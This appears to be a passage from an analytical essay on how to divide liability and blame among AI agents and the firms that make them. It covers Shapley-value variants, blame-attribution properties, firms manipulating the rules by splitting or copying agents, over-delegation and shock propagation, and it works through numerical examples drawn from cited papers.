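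Lando and Schweizer also consider mistakes that cancel out. A doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, a loss of 10, but a nurse forgets to give it, and the patient suffers a loss of 1 from going untreated. The ordinary Shapley value is 5 for the doctor and −4 for the nurse. If nobody can receive money for a mistake, the doctor pays the whole loss of 1. Under the NESS test, the nurse would be liable instead, because the nurse's omission caused the injury that happened. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value partly because it reflects the greater harm that the doctor nearly caused.

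### Rewarding an agent that adapts to its partners

A firm may also want to adapt its agent to the partners it actually has. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies whether blame rules encourage this. It measures a team's total failure as the gap between its best possible and actual performance. For each group of agents, it calculates how much the team would improve if that group behaved as well as possible while the other agents' behavior stayed the same.

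Besides efficiency and symmetry, they consider three properties:

- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's blame depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they all rise.
- Rationality: no group receives more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame never rises when it changes its behaviour in a way that leaves the actual team doing as well or better.

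The ordinary Shapley value is the only rule with efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity, but it lacks the other two properties. For instance, it violates rationality when two agents overdetermine a harm, because each bears half the loss even though neither could have prevented it alone.

A pipeline with only R and E shows how the ordinary Shapley value violates performance monotonicity. Suppose E's maker learns that R is careless and makes E hold every payment to a new account. This lowers the actual expected harm from 0.40 to 0.30. But with a competent retriever, the hold would only delay good payments and raise the harm from 0 to 0.20. The Shapley value averages the two changes, so E's charge rises by 0.05 although E has made the pipeline safer.

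The precedence Shapley value would lower E's charge by the full 0.10, because it counts only what E does with R's actual work. But R's charge would rise if its maker adapted it to a careless executor in a way that would do harm with a competent one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine performance monotonicity with efficiency, symmetry and a zero charge for agents that contribute nothing. Charging each agent for the improvement it could have made alone satisfies performance monotonicity, but in the supplier payment case, as shown earlier, the charges add up to nearly twice the harm. Another rule assigns as much blame as rationality allows, which is often very little. The Banzhaf index, which weights every coalition equally, lacks both efficiency and performance monotonicity and can assign more blame than there is harm.

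Their own proposal, average participation, takes every group that contains the agent and splits the improvement the group could have made equally among the members that matter. It then averages over all possible groups. The agent's own behaviour affects these improvements only through the actual result, so its charge falls when the result improves, as long as the same agents still matter. With competent substitutes as the standard, the method would charge R 0.224, D 0.199 and E 0.213, a total of 0.636. The company would bear the remaining €16,400 or so of the expected €80,000 loss.

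The rules were tested in a simulated grid where one agent steered and a second could override it, incurring a penalty. The second agent used a model of the first to plan when to intervene. Under average participation, the second agent received the least blame when its model was correct. Under the ordinary Shapley value, it could have reduced its blame by planning with an incorrect model.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also want uncertainty about how an agent behaved never to increase its blame. Their method guarantees this, but assigns less total blame as uncertainty grows. This protects innocent agents, but a firm could lower its charge by keeping poor logs, unless a court presumed that the missing records would have counted against it.

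Two later papers, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), instead adapt Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to teams that act over many steps. An agent's degree depends on how large a cause is and how much the agent participates in it. Like Chockler and Halpern's degrees, the agents' degrees are not shares of a total.

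### Splitting an agent

Firms can also change the list of players. Suppose two firms supply one agent each, and a loss of 1 occurs only if both agents fail. The ordinary Shapley value charges each firm one half. If the first firm splits its agent into two parts, and the loss now occurs only if both parts and the other firm's agent fail, each of the three players owes one third. The first firm now owes two thirds in total, although nothing about the loss has changed.

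Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use the same numbers for payments to people who supply training data. In general, if $n$ players are all necessary and one splits into $k$ necessary parts, its share grows by a factor of

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

Provably, no rule can pay exact Shapley values to whatever players are reported and also stop people from gaining by splitting into several identities. A fee for each extra identity limits the problem. With two original players and a fee of 10 percent of the total payment, a player gains from the first split, which adds 16.7 percent of the total to their share, but not from a second, which adds only 8.3 percent.

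Firms have a reason to split their agents when the shares are credit. This kind of split costs a firm money when the shares are charges for harm, but a different kind can save it money. Suppose one part of the agent chooses an email and the other copies the number, and a mistake by either is enough to spoil the payment. Both make mistakes, and the other firm's agent fails to notice the result. The two parts now owe one sixth each, so their maker pays a third instead of a half. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) finds that a voter who splits its votes between two identities can likewise raise or lower its Shapley share. Splitting can at most double the share, but it can reduce it by a factor that grows with the number of voters.

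Treating each firm as one player removes both effects. All of a firm's agents then join a coalition together, and each firm owes one half however many parts its agent has. But this gives firms a reason to change their legal structure. If three firms' agents must all fail for harm to occur, each firm owes a third. If two of the firms merge, their combined share falls from two thirds to one half. When the rule divides credit, a firm could gain by splitting into several companies.

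Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. They defend against it by valuing each data point separately and adding up the values of each owner's points. One owner's total then doesn't depend on how the others divide their data into companies. This works because everyone can agree on what counts as a data point. Agents have no such natural unit, since a maker can divide one program into five. Adding up the values of a firm's agents would therefore bring back the problem. An arbiter would do better to treat firms under common ownership as one player, which requires evidence about who owns them.

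The ordinary Shapley value resists some manipulation within a firm. Basteck and Huettner (2023) prove in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* that a group cannot raise its total by moving value among its own members if outsiders' contributions stay the same. In their example of search, display and email advertising, the managers of search and email can gain if reassigning credit between them also lowers what display appears to add. When they credit 12 points to email alone without adjusting its joint score with display, their combined share rises by 2.

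On a pure chain, the precedence Shapley value is better protected against splitting. If a firm divides its agent into consecutive parts, their marginal contributions add up to what the whole agent would have been charged. In the two-firm example, the upstream firm owes nothing and the downstream firm owes 1, whether or not either splits its agent. This protection disappears when agents work in parallel. If a firm splits one of two parallel agents into two consecutive parts and all the parts must fail, its second part comes last in two of the three admissible orders, so the firm's share again rises from one half to two thirds.

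### Moving an agent or adding an arrow

Firms would care more about their agents' positions in the chain under the precedence Shapley value. When a loss requires the involvement of several agents, it falls on whichever joins last. The maker of one of two parallel checkers could therefore avoid its half of such a loss by sending the other checker a report, even a useless one, so that the other joins last. The other maker would have a reason to refuse the report or to send its own first.

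Being last is an advantage when a loss is overdetermined, but firms selling checks would mostly expect losses that require several failures, so they would try to avoid being last. In the supplier payment, E's maker might respond to its high charge by improving E, as the company wants. It might instead raise its price, refuse the job or offer to check the account before D writes the instruction, when the check can't catch D's mistakes.

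Burnat and Davidson point out that the Priority-Aware Shapley Value does not verify the graph or weights when participants report them strategically. The agents' makers could lower their shares by adding arrows or harmless agents, so the graph should come from the company that connects the agents or from the logs.

### Copying useful work

Copying is mainly a problem when firms share credit. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer identical data, and each has a Shapley value of one half. If one of them submits a second copy, there are three interchangeable players, and the copier gets two thirds. Buyers gain nothing from the extra copy. In a pipeline that pays agents for useful answers, a firm could do the same by running one agent under several names.

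Researchers have proposed several defences:

- *Change the payoff function.* *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this with two parties that supplied images of handwritten digits. When model accuracy determined the payments, one party gained by adding four copies of its data. With the new function, the copies brought no gain.
- *Reduce the weights in the Shapley formula.* *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) shows that suitable weights remove the gain and preserve symmetry, linearity and the null player property. The payments may then add up to less than the group earned.
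- *Group copies into one player.* Burnat and Davidson do this using evidence such as similarity between examples. In tests on artificial data, copying and near-copying had raised payments to 1.74 times the honest level, and grouping brought them down to 0.96 times. Similarity can't reveal a seller who divides different examples among several accounts, so those cases need evidence of ownership.
- *Make copies join after the originals.* Lee and colleagues give this as one motive for precedence constraints. It requires a reliable record of who copied whom.

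The last defence does not carry over well to liability. When an original agent and its copy each make a mistake that is enough to cause a loss, the copier owes nothing, even if it could easily have tested the agent before using it.

### Too many handoffs

A sharing rule can also affect how many agents firms use. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, models this as a game. A regulator first chooses a liability share $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, which determines how much of the cost of handoffs developers bear. Developers then decide where to divide a sequential workflow between agents. Each handoff can lose context, make audits more expensive and obscure who is responsible.

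Hoshino proves that developers create too many handoffs whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. To see why, suppose the $n$th handoff is worth €6/$n$ to developers and costs everyone combined €1 (these numbers are not Hoshino's). Only the first six handoffs are worth their cost. If developers bear half of the cost, they keep adding handoffs until the benefit falls to €0.50, at the twelfth.

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would prevent this, but enforcement costs money, so the best share balances the gain from fewer handoffs against the cost of stricter enforcement. At that share, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss to about a quarter. Cheaper audits and better logs could therefore be worth more than they first appear.

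The theorem treats the number of handoffs as continuous and applies one liability share to all developers, so it does not compare ways of dividing a loss among them. It does suggest a concern about the precedence Shapley value, under which an upstream firm bears none of the harm that its handoffs cause only in combination with later failures. Such a firm would have little reason to avoid a risky handoff. The ordinary Shapley value gives it some reason by making it bear part of that harm, but usually not all of it.

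*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) considers firms that choose which contract to cancel after a shock. The shock forces one firm to cancel a contract, the firm on the other end must then cancel one of its own, and so on until the chain ends. Suppose the first firm can cause either a loss of 1.1 with no further losses or a loss of 1 that leads to nine more losses of 1. If it pays only for the direct loss, it saves 0.1 by choosing the second option, even though the total loss is then 10 instead of 1.1. A longer chain could make the total loss arbitrarily large.

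A router that chooses the next agent faces a similar decision. The precedence Shapley value avoids this mistake if it compares each agent with a competent substitute, because the router's charge then includes later losses that even competent agents could not have prevented. But calculating that charge requires estimating the outcomes of runs that never happened. Gudmundsson and colleagues want a rule that depends only on losses that occurred, leads firms to the cheapest path, gives pairs of firms no reason to collude and scales with the size of the loss. They prove that the only such rules charge each firm a fixed percentage of every loss, including losses on paths it had no part in.

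The proof assumes that no firm between the start and the end lies on every path. On a pure chain there is no path to choose, so other rules also satisfy the four conditions, including one that charges each firm for the loss it passes on. The model also takes the initial shock as given, so it does not address care taken to prevent one. A fixed percentage gives firms a weak incentive to take that care. If the makers of R, D and E each paid a third of every loss and D and E were competent, R's carelessness would add €10,000 to the expected loss but only about €3,300 to its maker's bill. R's maker would then skip a €5,000 test that was worth buying.
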